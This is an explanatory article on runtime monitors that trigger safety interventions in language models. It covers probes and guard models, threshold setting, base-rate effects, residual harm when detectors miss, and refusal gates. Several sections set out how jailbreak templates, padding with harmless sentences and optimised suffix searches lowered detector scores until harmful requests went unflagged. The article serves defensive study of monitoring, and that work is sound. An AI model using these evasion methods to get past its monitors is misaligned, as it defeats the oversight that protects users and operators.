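# Detection limits of runtime monitors that trigger safety interventions in language models

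## How a monitor triggers an intervention and how its errors are counted

A runtime monitor scores the text going into or out of a language model while the model is serving users. When the score is high enough, the monitor raises an alarm that triggers an intervention. The system then refuses the request, cuts the response short, or passes the exchange to a slower and more careful check. Companies add monitors because training a model to refuse harmful requests has proved unreliable. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) give this reason for their Google DeepMind work in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. That work contributed to the monitors that Google runs on its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks.

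An intervention acts only on what the monitor flags. If the monitor misses a harmful request, the only remaining safeguard is the model's own training, so the miss rate limits how much harm even a perfect intervention can prevent.

### One request, from prompt to alarm

When a user sends a request, the system splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long vector of numbers for that token. These vectors are the model's activations. After processing the prompt, the model picks the first response token, adds it to the text, and runs again to pick the next. The system could stop the response between any two tokens.

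The monitor runs alongside. At one point or at many, it turns what it has read into a single number, the score, and the system compares that number with a threshold that the operator chose beforehand. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, study about the simplest rule there could be for a monitor that scores every step: the alarm goes off at the first step where the score crosses the threshold, and the threshold stays the same throughout. (In their notation a low score means danger. Most other work has it the other way round, as does everything below.)

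The intervention that follows an alarm is a separate design choice. Schirmer and colleagues mention halting the response, calling a stronger verifier, or bringing in a human reviewer. Some systems use two thresholds. In one Gemini design, a monitor that uses little compute clears all requests below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the uncertain ones in between to a full language model.

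### What produces the score

Most of the monitors in this literature are either guard models or probes. A guard model, such as Llama Guard, ShieldGemma, WildGuard or Qwen3Guard, is a separate language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. It takes the text itself as input, and its score can be the probability it assigns to "unsafe" as the next word. A general-purpose model with a suitable prompt can do the same job. Either way, the operator runs a second language model alongside the first, which can double the computing bill if the two are of similar size.

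A probe is a small classifier that reads the protected model's activations. The linear version multiplies an activation vector *x* by a vector of learned weights *w*, adds a constant *b*, and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

score = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*)

Developers fit *w* and *b* on examples labelled harmful or harmless. The model already computes *x* while answering, so the probe adds almost no computation. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probe uses less than a ten-thousandth of the compute of a language-model classifier.

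Each vector covers one token, so a probe that reads a longer text needs a rule for combining many scores, and the choice of rule strongly affects its errors. Averaging dilutes the signal from a harmful paragraph in a very long prompt. In the Gemini tests, the linear probe that averaged its scores missed 99% of the attacks in very long contexts. Taking the highest score can cause false alarms instead. One probe that did this missed none of those attacks but flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

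### Where the monitor reads

A monitor that reads the user's full prompt can act before the model produces any output. At that point it has no response to examine and cannot determine whether the model would have refused on its own. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, compares seven monitors, four of which are guard models that read only the prompt text.

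Karne's linear probe and the Latent Guard method both read the model's activations at the last prompt token. Each token's activations draw on all the tokens before it, so the vector at this position works as a compressed summary of the request, taken just before the response starts. Latent Guard compares this vector with average vectors for harmful and for harmless prompts. The weakness of reading this position is that the summary comes from the protected model itself. If that model represents a harmful request much as it represents harmless ones, the probe has little other information to use.

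A monitor can judge the *response prefix*, the part of the response that exists when it gives its verdict. The prefix is evidence of what the model is actually giving the user. *From Judgment to Interference* contrasts full detection, where the monitor waits for the complete response, with partial detection, where it judges midway and can stop the rest. In that paper, a monitor trained for partial detection scored above 0.95 on macro F1 (a measure that combines misses and false alarms) after seeing 18% of the response on average. But the monitor cannot see the rest of the response, and the opening may reveal little about it. If the system streams its output, the user has already read the text that came before the alarm.

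The widest view a monitor can take is the whole conversation so far, including the earlier messages and the unfinished response. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes a classifier that checks the prompt first and then keeps judging the response against that prompt as tokens arrive. Some responses look harmless unless they are read alongside the request. The wider view used about 50% more computing than Anthropic's previous system, and it still leaves out the next message and anything the same person asks in another conversation.

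Where a monitor reads matters most under deliberate attack. A jailbreak is an input written to make a model give an answer it would normally refuse. A multi-turn attack spreads a harmful aim over several messages, each of which may look harmless, so a monitor that reads only the latest message may never receive the evidence it needs.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Every verdict falls into one of four cells.

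| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Hit | Miss |
| Harmless request | False alarm | Correct silence |

Recall is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags (hits ÷ (hits + misses)), and the miss rate is one minus recall. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases that it flags (false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct silences)). Recall uses only the top row and FPR only the bottom row, so neither measures how common harmful requests are.

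Lowering the threshold raises both recall and FPR. The usual practice is to fix the FPR first and then measure recall. Karne ran each monitor on 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, set the threshold where the monitor flagged 1% of them, and kept that threshold for every later test. Setting the threshold this way requires no harmful examples. Recall then depends on the harmful inputs, and it can collapse when people word their requests differently, even if the FPR on ordinary traffic stays the same.

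Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that an operator needs at least 59 independent harmless cases to certify, with 95% confidence, that some threshold keeps the FPR at or below 5%. The same formula gives 299 cases for an FPR limit of 1%.

Comparisons between monitors also mean little unless both have the same false positive rate (FPR). *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) uses the protected models' own refusals as the baseline. On reworded prompts, those models refused about 32% of the harmful requests and 4.5% of the harmless ones. At the same FPR, Latent Guard caught 23% of the harmful requests.

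Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful attempts that end in a response judged harmful. It measures the whole system, including the judge, rather than the monitor alone. A request that the monitor catches still adds to ASR if the intervention fails, while one that it misses does not if the model refuses it anyway. ASR can therefore be low with a poor monitor if the model is cautious, so Karne also computes recall over only the requests that the model would answer.

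### Why operators keep thresholds strict

If a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, a monitor with 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate catches 80 of the harmful ones. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless requests, which makes 9,999 false alarms. Only 80 of the 10,079 alarms, or less than 1%, are correct.

Better recall hardly helps, because even a monitor that caught all 100 positives would be right in only about 1% of its alarms. Cutting the FPR to 0.01% helps more, since it leaves about 100 false alarms. If recall stayed at 80%, 44% of all alarms would then be correct, but recall generally falls because the stricter threshold also misses some positives that the monitor would otherwise catch.

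Axelsson (1999) made this argument in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, using the example of a small computer installation that logs a million records a day, about 20 of them left by intruders. A detector that catches every intrusion would still need an FPR of around 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. Axelsson expected that a security officer faced with mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore them all.

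In general, if π is the share of cases that are harmful, the share of alarms that are correct (the precision) is

precision = π · recall ÷ (π · recall + (1 − π) · FPR)

and a published precision figure is only as good as the π behind it. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of detectors for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases. One of the detectors they tested themselves had a recall of 77% and an FPR of 19%. With 2% of sessions under attack, that comes to 12.2 false alerts for every true one, and at 0.1% the precision drops to 0.4%.

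Papers that do adjust for rarity often assume a fairly high base rate. *StepShield* (2026) reports that 60% of one monitor's alarms are correct at a base rate of 8.1%, with 95.4% recall and an FPR of 5.6%. With the same recall and FPR, fewer than 0.2% of alarms would be correct in the example above, where 1 request in 10,000 is harmful. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) assumes a base rate of 8%, and even then more than half of the alarms from two of the models it tests are false. The right rate for a public chatbot is uncertain, and 1 in 10,000 is only an illustration, but 8% looks high for ordinary traffic.

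The harm a false alarm does depends on the intervention. If an alarm triggers a refusal, 9,999 people in the example are refused for no reason. If it triggers a second check, the operator runs some extra computation and the user may notice nothing. Cunningham and colleagues therefore let the first stage of one of their systems pass about 10% of traffic to the second, while their final system flags 0.05% of production traffic. Kramár and colleagues weight the FPR on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the miss rate when choosing a threshold. An FPR of 1%, the standard setting in much of the research, is high compared with that 0.05%.

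### How a high AUROC can go with low recall

Researchers often summarise a monitor by its AUROC, a single number that does not depend on the choice of threshold. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against FPR across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

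A monitor can have a high AUROC and still catch no harmful prompts at a strict threshold. For example, a test set might contain 1,000 harmless prompts and 100 harmful ones. Fifty of the harmless prompts, perhaps questions about crime novels, score above every harmful prompt, and the other 950 score below all of them. Each harmful prompt outranks 95% of the harmless ones, so the AUROC is 0.95. But an FPR of 1% allows only ten false alarms, so the threshold must be above most of those fifty prompts and therefore above every harmful one, which makes recall zero. The two measures differ because AUROC averages over all pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, and recall at a strict threshold depends on the few harmless prompts with the highest scores.

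Real monitors show this problem too, mostly in milder form, though a few are nearly as bad. On harmful requests in indirect wording, Karne found that WildGuard had an AUROC of 0.96 but flagged only 54% of them at an FPR of 1%. A probe on the protected model's activations had an AUROC of 0.92 and flagged 45%. Gao reports that an activation monitor for agents had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of 38 harmful cases at the threshold meant to give 5% false alarms. Gao notes that the test had too few harmful cases to support a firm claim.

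In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tested one guard model at progressively stricter thresholds. At the default threshold, it caught 76.9% of unsafe text, averaged over nine test sets, with an FPR of 15.3%. At an FPR of 1%, it caught 13.8%. The guard wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict, which pushed its scores towards the extremes. Its mistakes on harmless text therefore came with near-total confidence, and the threshold had to be raised to exclude them. A version that answered directly was less accurate overall but caught 40.0% at an FPR of 1%.

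Each additional check gives a monitor another chance to raise a false alarm. If each check has an FPR of *p* and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* checks is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. In Gao's example, an FPR of 5% per check becomes a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten checks. Successive checks on one response overlap heavily, so the real figure should be lower, but without knowing how the scores depend on each other, one can say only that it lies between *p* and *np*. Schirmer and colleagues deal with this by counting at most one false alarm per harmless response, wherever it occurs, and setting the threshold on that count. The threshold then has to clear the highest score a harmless response reaches at any point, so it is stricter than a threshold for a single check and lowers recall somewhat.

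## Why a refusal gate cannot prevent the harm its detector misses

A refusal gate is a monitor whose alarm makes the system refuse a request. The system can send a fixed message in place of the model's answer, or change the model's activations so that the model writes the refusal itself. Neither method affects the requests that the monitor misses, so the gate cannot prevent the harm that results from them.

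### The residual floor

The calculation needs three numbers:

- *c* is the share of harmful requests that the model answers when no monitor is present.
- *r* is the monitor's recall on those answered requests.
- *e* is the share of alarms on those requests for which the intervention works.

The monitor flags a share *r* of the requests that the model would answer, and the intervention stops a share *e* of the flagged ones. The gate therefore prevents *c* · *r* · *e*, and the rest is the residual compliance:

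residual compliance = *c*(1 − *r* · *e*)

If the intervention works every time, *e* is 1 and residual compliance drops to *c*(1 − *r*), the residual floor. Failed interventions add *c* · *r*(1 − *e*) to this floor, and a better intervention can remove only that part.

Suppose a model answers 40% of harmful requests, the monitor catches 70% of those, and the intervention works on 95% of alarms. The residual compliance, meaning the share of harmful requests that still get a harmful answer, is 0.40 × (1 − 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.134. A perfect intervention would lower it only to the floor of 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12, because the monitor misses 30% of the requests the model answers. Raising recall to 0.90 with the original intervention would lower it to 0.058.

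Recall matters more here mainly because it has more room to improve. It is 30 percentage points short of perfect, while *e* is only 5 points short. One extra point of recall lowers the residual by 0.0038, not much more than the 0.0028 from one extra point of *e*. If the values were swapped, with recall at 0.95 and *e* at 0.70, the residual would still be 0.134, but the floor would be 0.02 and improving the intervention would matter more.

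### Why overall recall gives the wrong floor

The *r* in the formula covers only requests that the model would answer. Most evaluations report recall over all harmful requests, and putting that figure into the formula can give a floor that is far too low. Here is how 100 harmful requests might divide:

| | Flagged | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Model would refuse (60) | 57 | 3 |
| Model would answer (40) | 28 | 12 |

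The floor is 0.12, because 12 of the 100 requests get past both the monitor and the model. Calculating it from the monitor's overall recall of 0.85 (85 of the 100 requests caught) gives 0.40 × 0.15 = 0.06, half the true value. That recall includes the 57 hits in the top row, which are correct detections but prevent no harm, since the model would have refused those requests anyway.

Overall recall becomes a worse measure of how well a monitor catches answered harmful requests as the model refuses more of them. If a model answers only 5% of harmful requests, a monitor could flag every request the model refuses, miss every one it answers, and still have an overall recall of 0.95. Karne therefore asks evaluators to report recall on answered requests alongside the usual figures.

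### A gate that steers the model towards refusal

In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) built a gate that allows detection and intervention to be studied separately. They mainly wanted to find out whether models with different internal designs represent refusal in the same way. Most language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to move information between tokens. The main test model, Falcon-Mamba-7B, is a state-space model, which carries information forward in a running internal state.

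Bosco and Srinivasan's detector is a linear probe that scores the prompt once, before the response begins, using activations averaged over the prompt. If the estimated probability of harm is above 0.5, the gate switches on for the whole response. Otherwise, the model runs unchanged. They chose not to check every token because the tokens that follow a flagged prompt also score as harmful, so the gate would keep triggering itself.

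To build the intervention, they took the average activation on harmful prompts, subtracted the average on harmless ones, and scaled the result to length one. This vector, *û*, is the refusal direction. While the gate is on, the system adds a multiple of it to the output *y* of each of eight chosen layers:

*y* → *y* + *αû*

The number *α* sets the steering strength. If it is too low, the model still complies, and if it is too high, the text becomes repetitive and incoherent. The refusal direction differs from the probe's weight vector *w*, which detects harm well but does not produce refusals when the system adds it. An earlier method, conditional activation steering (CAST), also detects first and then steers.

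Bosco and Srinivasan tested three kinds of jailbreak on Falcon-Mamba, with 200 harmful prompts each and a guard model as the judge:

| Jailbreak | ASR without gate | ASR with gate | Implied *e* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix injection (dictating how the response begins) | 98.0% | 5.0% | 0.95 |
| Fictional framing | 87.0% | 16.5% | 0.81 |
| Persona roleplay | 81.5% | 30.0% | 0.63 |

The detector flagged every harmful prompt in these templates, so *r* was 1 and the floor was zero. Any attack success remaining in the "with gate" column is therefore a failure of the intervention, and the last column gives *e*, calculated from the other two. Under roleplay, the steered model often opened with a disclaimer and then gradually went back to helping. On Mistral-7B, a transformer, the same kind of steering raised roleplay ASR from 63.5% to 78.0%. The formula cannot represent this increase because it assumes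 that an alarm never makes things worse.

These figures also come from responses of only 64 tokens. With 256 tokens, the attack success rate on Falcon-Mamba rose to 17.5% under prefix injection and 55.0% under roleplay, and most of the steered text was incoherent. Bosco and Srinivasan found no steering strength that both stopped the attacks and kept the longer responses readable.

### A fixed refusal works as well

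Steering is delicate, and a simpler intervention might work as well. Bosco and Srinivasan kept the detector but replaced steering with a fixed refusal message. In this comparison, which judged responses by searching for refusal phrases instead of using the guard model, both versions reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 0%. On OR-Bench-hard, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, the unprotected model refused 32.5% of prompts, compared with 46.3% with the steering gate and 47.5% with the fixed message. The detector wrongly flagged 21% of these prompts, which raised the refusal rate in both versions.

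Bosco and Srinivasan conclude that their gate adds no defensive strength of its own, and they present it as evidence about where refusal can be read inside a model. Steering is probably a weaker defense than returning a fixed message, because a fixed message cannot drift into compliance halfway through. The detector flagged all the roleplay prompts, so a fixed message would have reduced the attack success rate on them to zero, whereas steering left it at 30%.

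They also tried steering on every prompt, without a detector. ASR on Falcon-Mamba was the same as with the gate, but the model refused 86.0% of the harmless prompts in their main test set, compared with 12.0% both with the gate and without any protection. Steering every prompt is equivalent to using a monitor with perfect recall and an FPR of 100%. It has no residual floor, but few people would want to use the model. A detector is meant to spare harmless requests from steering, but using one introduces the floor.

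### When the detector misses

Bosco and Srinivasan write that an adversary who gets harm past the detector in a detect-then-act defence "recovers the undefended model". Several tests in their appendix show this happening.

In one of them, they padded harmful prompts with harmless sentences, which lowered the average score. With two added sentences, the detector still fired and ASR was 2.5%. With more than two, detection fell sharply. The table compares the results with the residual floor, assuming the unprotected model would answer 98% of the padded prompts, as it did under prefix injection.

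| Added sentences | Prompts flagged | Predicted floor | Measured ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81% | 18.6% | 19.0% |
| 6 | 30% | 68.6% | 67.0% |
| 8 | 6% | 92.1% | 90.0% |

The measured ASR stays within about two points of the floor. It falls slightly below the floor in the last two rows, perhaps because the padding made the model itself a little less likely to comply. The steering was the same in every row, but by the last row it hardly affected the ASR.

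A more determined attacker can target the detector itself. Bosco and Srinivasan searched for text that would lower the detector's score as far as possible when added to a prompt. The share of prompts the detector flagged fell from 100% to 0%, and the attack success rate rose from 6.7% to 95.0%.

Both failures turned out to be fixable. Even with the added text, harmful prompts scored well above harmless ones, and the threshold was simply in the wrong place. When Bosco and Srinivasan reset it to allow 1% false alarms on harmless prompts, the detector again flagged every attacked prompt. A different way of combining the token scores also worked:

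score = Σ *wₜsₜ*, with *wₜ* proportional to exp(*τsₜ*)

Here *sₜ* is the score of token *t*, and *τ* controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. Padding scores low, so it gets almost no weight. A new search aimed at this version got no prompts past it. But all these attacks add text to the harmful request without changing the request itself. Bosco and Srinivasan did not test attackers who reword the request, and indirect wording cut recall to around half for two of the monitors that Karne tested.

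### Attacks tuned against the gate

The abstract reports that the Falcon-Mamba gate holds against an attacker who tunes prompts against the defence. The detector flagged all 100 attacked prompts, and the attack success rate was 1.0%, compared with 15.0% for the same prompts on the unprotected model. This result is narrower than it may sound because, according to the appendix, the attacker tuned the prompts to make the model comply with the steering switched on, and did not target the detector's score. The attack was also fairly weak, since it succeeded only 15.0% of the time without the defence.

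The same kind of attack did more damage on Mistral-7B. Over three runs with 300 prompts in total, a standard optimised attack succeeded 17.7% of the time on the unprotected model and 3.7% of the time with the gate. After the attacker tuned the prompts against steering that was always on, the success rate with the gate rose to 15.3%. When Bosco and Srinivasan left the steering on for every prompt, the tuned attack succeeded only 2.3% of the time. The steering still worked, but the tuned prompts had lowered the detector's scores, so the gate applied steering at fewer layers.

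These percentages come from ShieldGemma, which judged the whole response. Llama Guard, the study's main judge, gave much higher figures. The appendix reports them for only one run, in which the gate showed no benefit against the tuned attack (44.0% with the gate, 42.0% without). Bosco and Srinivasan attribute Llama Guard's results to the agreeable opening that the attack forces, which Llama Guard may count as compliance even if a refusal follows. Two raters who labelled a sample of responses by hand found that Llama Guard's errors all overstated attack success, but only verdicts from Falcon-Mamba were available for that check.

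The clearest miss came from a widely known persona template, used without tuning. On RWKV-6, a recurrent model without attention, the detector flagged 100% of plain harmful prompts but none of them once the template surrounded the request. The responses were byte-for-byte identical with and without the gate. Forcing the steering on without the detector lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 19.0% to 8.0%, so the gate had failed to trigger an intervention that would have helped. A second detector, trained on a Llama model and mapped into RWKV-6's activations, missed the same prompts, so adding another detector does not necessarily prevent more harm.

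### False alarms on harmless prompts in jailbreak templates

A detector can also reach high recall by recognising jailbreak templates rather than harm. In a typical test, the harmful prompts come inside these templates and the harmless ones do not, so recognising the templates is enough to score well. Bosco and Srinivasan checked for this by putting harmless requests into the same templates. A detector trained only on plain prompts flagged 78% of these harmless requests on Falcon-Mamba and 100% on both Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

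Adding harmless prompts in templates to the training data brought all three figures down to 0%, and the detectors still flagged every harmful prompt. Zamba2-7B combines attention with state-space layers, and Bosco and Srinivasan tried a detector on each kind. Retraining fixed the attention detector, but the state-space detector still flagged 100% of the harmless prompts in templates. They say it has no usable trigger.

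Template reading affects the floor as well as false alarms, because a detector's 100% recall may not hold for a new template, or for a request without one, if it depends on the template. The gate's apparent lack of false refusals also calls for caution. Bosco and Srinivasan measured it on the same type of harmless prompt that they had trained the detector to pass, and they call it a weak test themselves. The 21% false alarm rate on OR-Bench-hard is probably a better guide to how the detector handles unfamiliar prompts.

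### A proof that some prompt always gets through

Better detectors miss less harm, but Vassilev (2026) argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that no detector can reduce the missed harm to zero. Apostol Vassilev is a senior scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the article in May 2026. He claims that for any finite set of guardrails, which include monitors of prompts and responses, some prompt will get past them.

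The argument adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, which established that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement. Vassilev (2025) sets out the steps in the preprint:

1. The set of forbidden prompts is infinite, because anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by putting a harmless sentence in front of it.
2. For a large number *n* and a forbidden prompt *x*, take the statement "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n*". Only finitely many programs have length *n* or less, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
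3. Suppose some checker could verify the statement for one of them. A program could then go through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and output the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof.
4. Only one part of that program grows with *n*, and that is the number *n* itself, which takes about log₂ *n* bits to write down. For large *n*, the program is therefore shorter than *n*. But it outputs a prompt that, according to the checker, no program that short can output.

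This is a contradiction, so there are true statements about forbidden prompts that the checker can never verify. Real models have a maximum prompt length, and Vassilev gives a second version of the theorem for that case.

The argument is weakest where it moves from this result to jailbreaks. The statement that the checker cannot verify is about the length of computer programs, and a monitor can flag *x* as harmful without any information about the shortest program that outputs it. The claim also cannot be true of all guardrails, because a filter that blocks every prompt misses nothing. At most it applies to guardrails that let a useful range of requests through. The conclusion is still plausible for those because people can word the same request in practically endless ways and nobody can test them all, a more ordinary reason that Vassilev also gives.

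Even if the theorem holds exactly as Vassilev states it, it implies only that a monitor's recall over all possible prompts is below 1. This is true whether the monitor misses one harmful request in a billion or half of them, so the theorem does not determine the size of the floor. With *c* at 0.40, the floor is 0.0000000004 in the first case and 0.20 in the second. The miss rate depends on which prompts people send, which the proof does not cover.

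The work also contains no method for finding the prompts that get through, as NIST points out in its June 2026 account. How easily an attacker can find one matters a great deal in practice, because prompts are easy to copy. If a monitor misses only one prompt, but copies of that prompt grow to half of all harmful requests, the monitor's recall falls to 50%.

Vassilev therefore recommends that developers keep searching for such prompts before attackers find them, update the guardrails each time they find one, and prepare to limit the damage when one gets through. NIST says the aim is to make finding new exploits take more resources than attackers have. The resources needed can be small at first. The search that brought Falcon-Mamba's detector from flagging everything to flagging nothing tried 9,600 candidates, although it needed access to the detector's scores, which an outside attacker would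 not normally have.

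## A probe read just before the response begins

A probe that reads the last token of the prompt can trigger an intervention from the first word of the response, but its decision depends on a single vector. It can detect harmful content earlier in the prompt only if that vector still encodes it after the model has processed the text that follows.

### SafeSwitch

Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSwitch*, describe a gate with two small probes. In the later layers of Llama-3.1-8B, they found that the boundary between harmless and harmful requests runs almost perpendicular to the boundary between requests the model refuses and requests it answers. They therefore trained one probe to estimate how likely the request is to be harmful and another to estimate how likely the model is to comply, and multiplied the two estimates:

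p(unsafe response) = p(harmful request) × p(compliance)

If the product is above 0.5, the system switches to a refusal head. The head of a language model is its final matrix, which turns the last activation vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Han and colleagues trained this second head on refusals that GPT-4 had written, each with an explanation. The layers below the head stay the same, so the system can reuse everything the model has already computed.

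The gate can run at the last prompt token, where the combined probes reached an F1 score above 85%. Letting the model write three tokens first raised this to over 90% on Llama, because the start of a response helps to predict compliance. Han and colleagues used the three-token version in their main experiments. The harmful-request probe is less accurate at later tokens, so they recommend taking its estimate before the response starts. The gate multiplies this estimate by the compliance estimate, and neither can exceed 1. If the harmful-request probe misses a request by scoring it below 0.5, the product is also below 0.5 and the refusal head stays off, however high the compliance estimate is.

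An earlier version of the work, *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior* (2025), includes these results for Llama-3.1-8B. SORRY-Bench contains harmful requests in 45 categories. A higher score in the last column means fewer needless refusals.

| Set-up | Harmful SORRY-Bench requests answered | Score on harmless requests that look harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.1% | 73.5 |
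| Refusal head always on | 2.3% | 36.5 |
| SafeSwitch | 6.6% | 62.5 |

The rate of harmful answers is 2.3% with the refusal head always on and 6.6% with the gate, so probe misses seem to account for about two thirds of the harmful answers that remain under SafeSwitch. If the refusal head works equally well on flagged and missed requests, the formula for residual compliance gives the probes a recall of roughly 92% on requests the model would otherwise answer.

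Han and colleagues trained both the probes and the refusal head on SORRY-Bench requests, which made the test conditions favourable. When they trained the head only on a different benchmark, the model still answered 29.6% of the SORRY-Bench requests, though this is a weakness of the intervention rather than the probes.

To keep the probes from learning sentence structure, the researchers had GPT-4 write a harmless version of each harmful request, with the same structure but different content words. These harmless versions don't prepare a probe for extra text around a request, and the error analysis suggests that this is a weakness. The probes often missed harmful requests hidden among harmless ones. One missed prompt asked for an explanation of quantum computers, a piece of code and an insult about someone's parenting.

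### The same requests inside jailbreak templates

In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) measured how much the text around a request affects SafeSwitch-type probes, which read only the last prompt token. Doda used the released SafeSwitch probe for Llama and trained similar ones for Mistral-7B and OLMo3-7B on the same plain harmful and harmless prompts. Each probe scored held-out requests from SORRY-Bench, first in plain form and then inside jailbreak templates, which made 900 wrapped prompts per model. It also scored the XSTest prompts, which are harmless but resemble dangerous ones. The threshold was 0.5 throughout.

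| Model | Plain harmful requests flagged | Wrapped harmful requests flagged | Drop in recall | Harmless XSTest prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.0% | 72.2% | 22.8 points | 23.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 94.6% | 86.9% | 7.7 points | 32.5% |
| OLMo3-7B | 95.0% | 63.6% | 31.4 points | 36.0% |

On OLMo3, the miss rate rose from 5.0% to 36.4%. The same probes flagged at least 96% of plain harmful requests from two other benchmarks, so unfamiliar requests do not explain the increase. *Maybe I Should Not Answer That, but*, which also proposes a light detector followed by a safer model, reports that the last token's final activations are enough to detect unsafe prompts robustly. Doda's results agree with this for plain requests but not for wrapped ones.

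Lowering the threshold would catch more wrapped requests, but it would also flag more XSTest prompts, where the probes already raise too many false alarms. XSTest is deliberately hard, so the false positive rate on ordinary traffic should be lower. The table is also not enough to determine the residual floor, because Doda counted alarms but did not record which wrapped requests the models would have answered.

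### What the last token loses

One possible explanation is that the probe is too small. It first multiplies the activation vector by a matrix *W* with 64 rows, which reduces thousands of numbers to 64 and might lose the signal. Doda trained wider versions with up to 1,024 rows. At the largest width, recall on wrapped requests rose from 72.2% to 78.0% on Llama, hardly changed on Mistral (86.9% to 87.6%) and fell on OLMo3 (63.6% to 55.7%).

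Doda then examined which differences between prompts the 64-row probe can register at all. Any part of an activation vector that is perpendicular to every row of *W* disappears in the multiplication. For a direction *d* of length one, the visible share is

*E*(*d*) = ‖Π*d*‖²

where Π projects *d* onto the space that the rows of *W* span. Doda took the average vector of the missed jailbreaks, subtracted the average vector of the harmless training prompts, and scaled the result to length one. The visible share of this direction was 3.5% on Llama, 2.4% on Mistral and 3.2% on OLMo3, so more than 96% of what separates missed jailbreaks from harmless prompts is outside what the probe reads.

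The probe detects the direction that separates plain harmful prompts from harmless ones well, even though that direction's visible share is only 9.0% to 12.6%. A random direction among Llama's 4,096 dimensions would have an expected share of 64/4,096, or 1.6%. The missed jailbreaks are therefore faintly visible to the probe. Within the space the probe reads, the difference between caught and missed jailbreaks points largely the same way as the difference between plain harmful and harmless prompts (cosine similarity 0.68 to 0.78). This suggests that the probe catches a wrapped request when its last-token vector still resembles that of a plain harmful request.

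The evidence of harm might still be present earlier in the prompt, so Doda ran the same probe at every token. This required finding the original request inside the template by matching tokens, which worked for 279 of the 696 misses across the three models. In all 279, the probe's score crossed the threshold somewhere within the request but fell below it by the last token. On Llama, the highest score within the request was 0.998 and the last-token score was 0.174. Plain harmful requests still scored about 0.89 or higher at the last token. The other 417 misses remain unexplained and may include templates that disguise the request itself.

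### Why taking the highest score fails

Keeping the highest score from any token can catch a jailbreak when the probe fires on the request and then stops. When Doda tried this, it flagged every jailbreak but also every harmless XSTest prompt. On Llama, the XSTest prompts had an average last-token score of 0.229 and an average highest score of 0.998.

This is probably because the probe was trained only on last-token vectors. Vectors from the middle of a prompt are a different kind of input, and the probe was not trained to score them low when the prompt is harmless.

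This result also weakens the evidence from the 279 located requests. If the probe scores high somewhere in every harmless prompt, a high score within a harmful request does not show that it detected the harm. Doda did not include harmless requests inside the same templates, which would have been a useful comparison. The score's collapse by the last token still distinguishes wrapped harmful requests from plain ones.

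### A model of the whole trajectory

Doda's alternative uses the whole sequence of activation vectors across the user's text. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which these vectors vary most, and keeping the top 64 reduces each token's vector to 64 numbers, *zₜ*. Doda then fits two hidden Markov models, one to sequences from plain harmful prompts and one to sequences from harmless prompts.

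A hidden Markov model treats each token as belonging to one of a few unobserved states, in this case two. Each state has its own average vector and its own spread around that average, and fixed probabilities govern the moves between states from one token to the next. The probability of a whole sequence is the sum over every possible path through the states. The monitor's score compares the two models:

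score = (1/*T*) · [log *p*_harmful(*z*₁, …, *z_T*) − log *p*_harmless(*z*₁, …, *z_T*)]

A positive score means the sequence fits the model of harmful prompts better. Every token contributes, so one stray value has little effect. Dividing by the number of tokens *T* keeps long prompts from getting extreme scores just because they are long. Doda chose the threshold on the plain training prompts, without using jailbreaks or XSTest prompts.

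| Model | Wrapped requests flagged | Last-token misses recovered | Harmless XSTest prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.1% | 236 of 250 | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.0% | 106 of 118 | 15.0% |
| OLMo3-7B | 97.0% | 310 of 328 | 6.0% |

Recall rose and false alarms fell on all three models, which changing the threshold could not have achieved. PCA also keeps more of the relevant information. The space it selects contained 11.5% of the missed-jailbreak direction on Llama, 29.2% on Mistral and 33.7% on OLMo3.

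The results may partly reflect the templates, which were used only with the harmful test prompts. A model that scored any long, strange prompt as harmful would therefore do well here. Bosco and Srinivasan's detectors made this mistake when trained only on plain prompts. Doda checked whether the score follows prompt length within each test set and found correlations between −0.03 and 0.48. That makes length an unlikely explanation for differences within a set, but the check does not compare long jailbreaks with short harmless questions.

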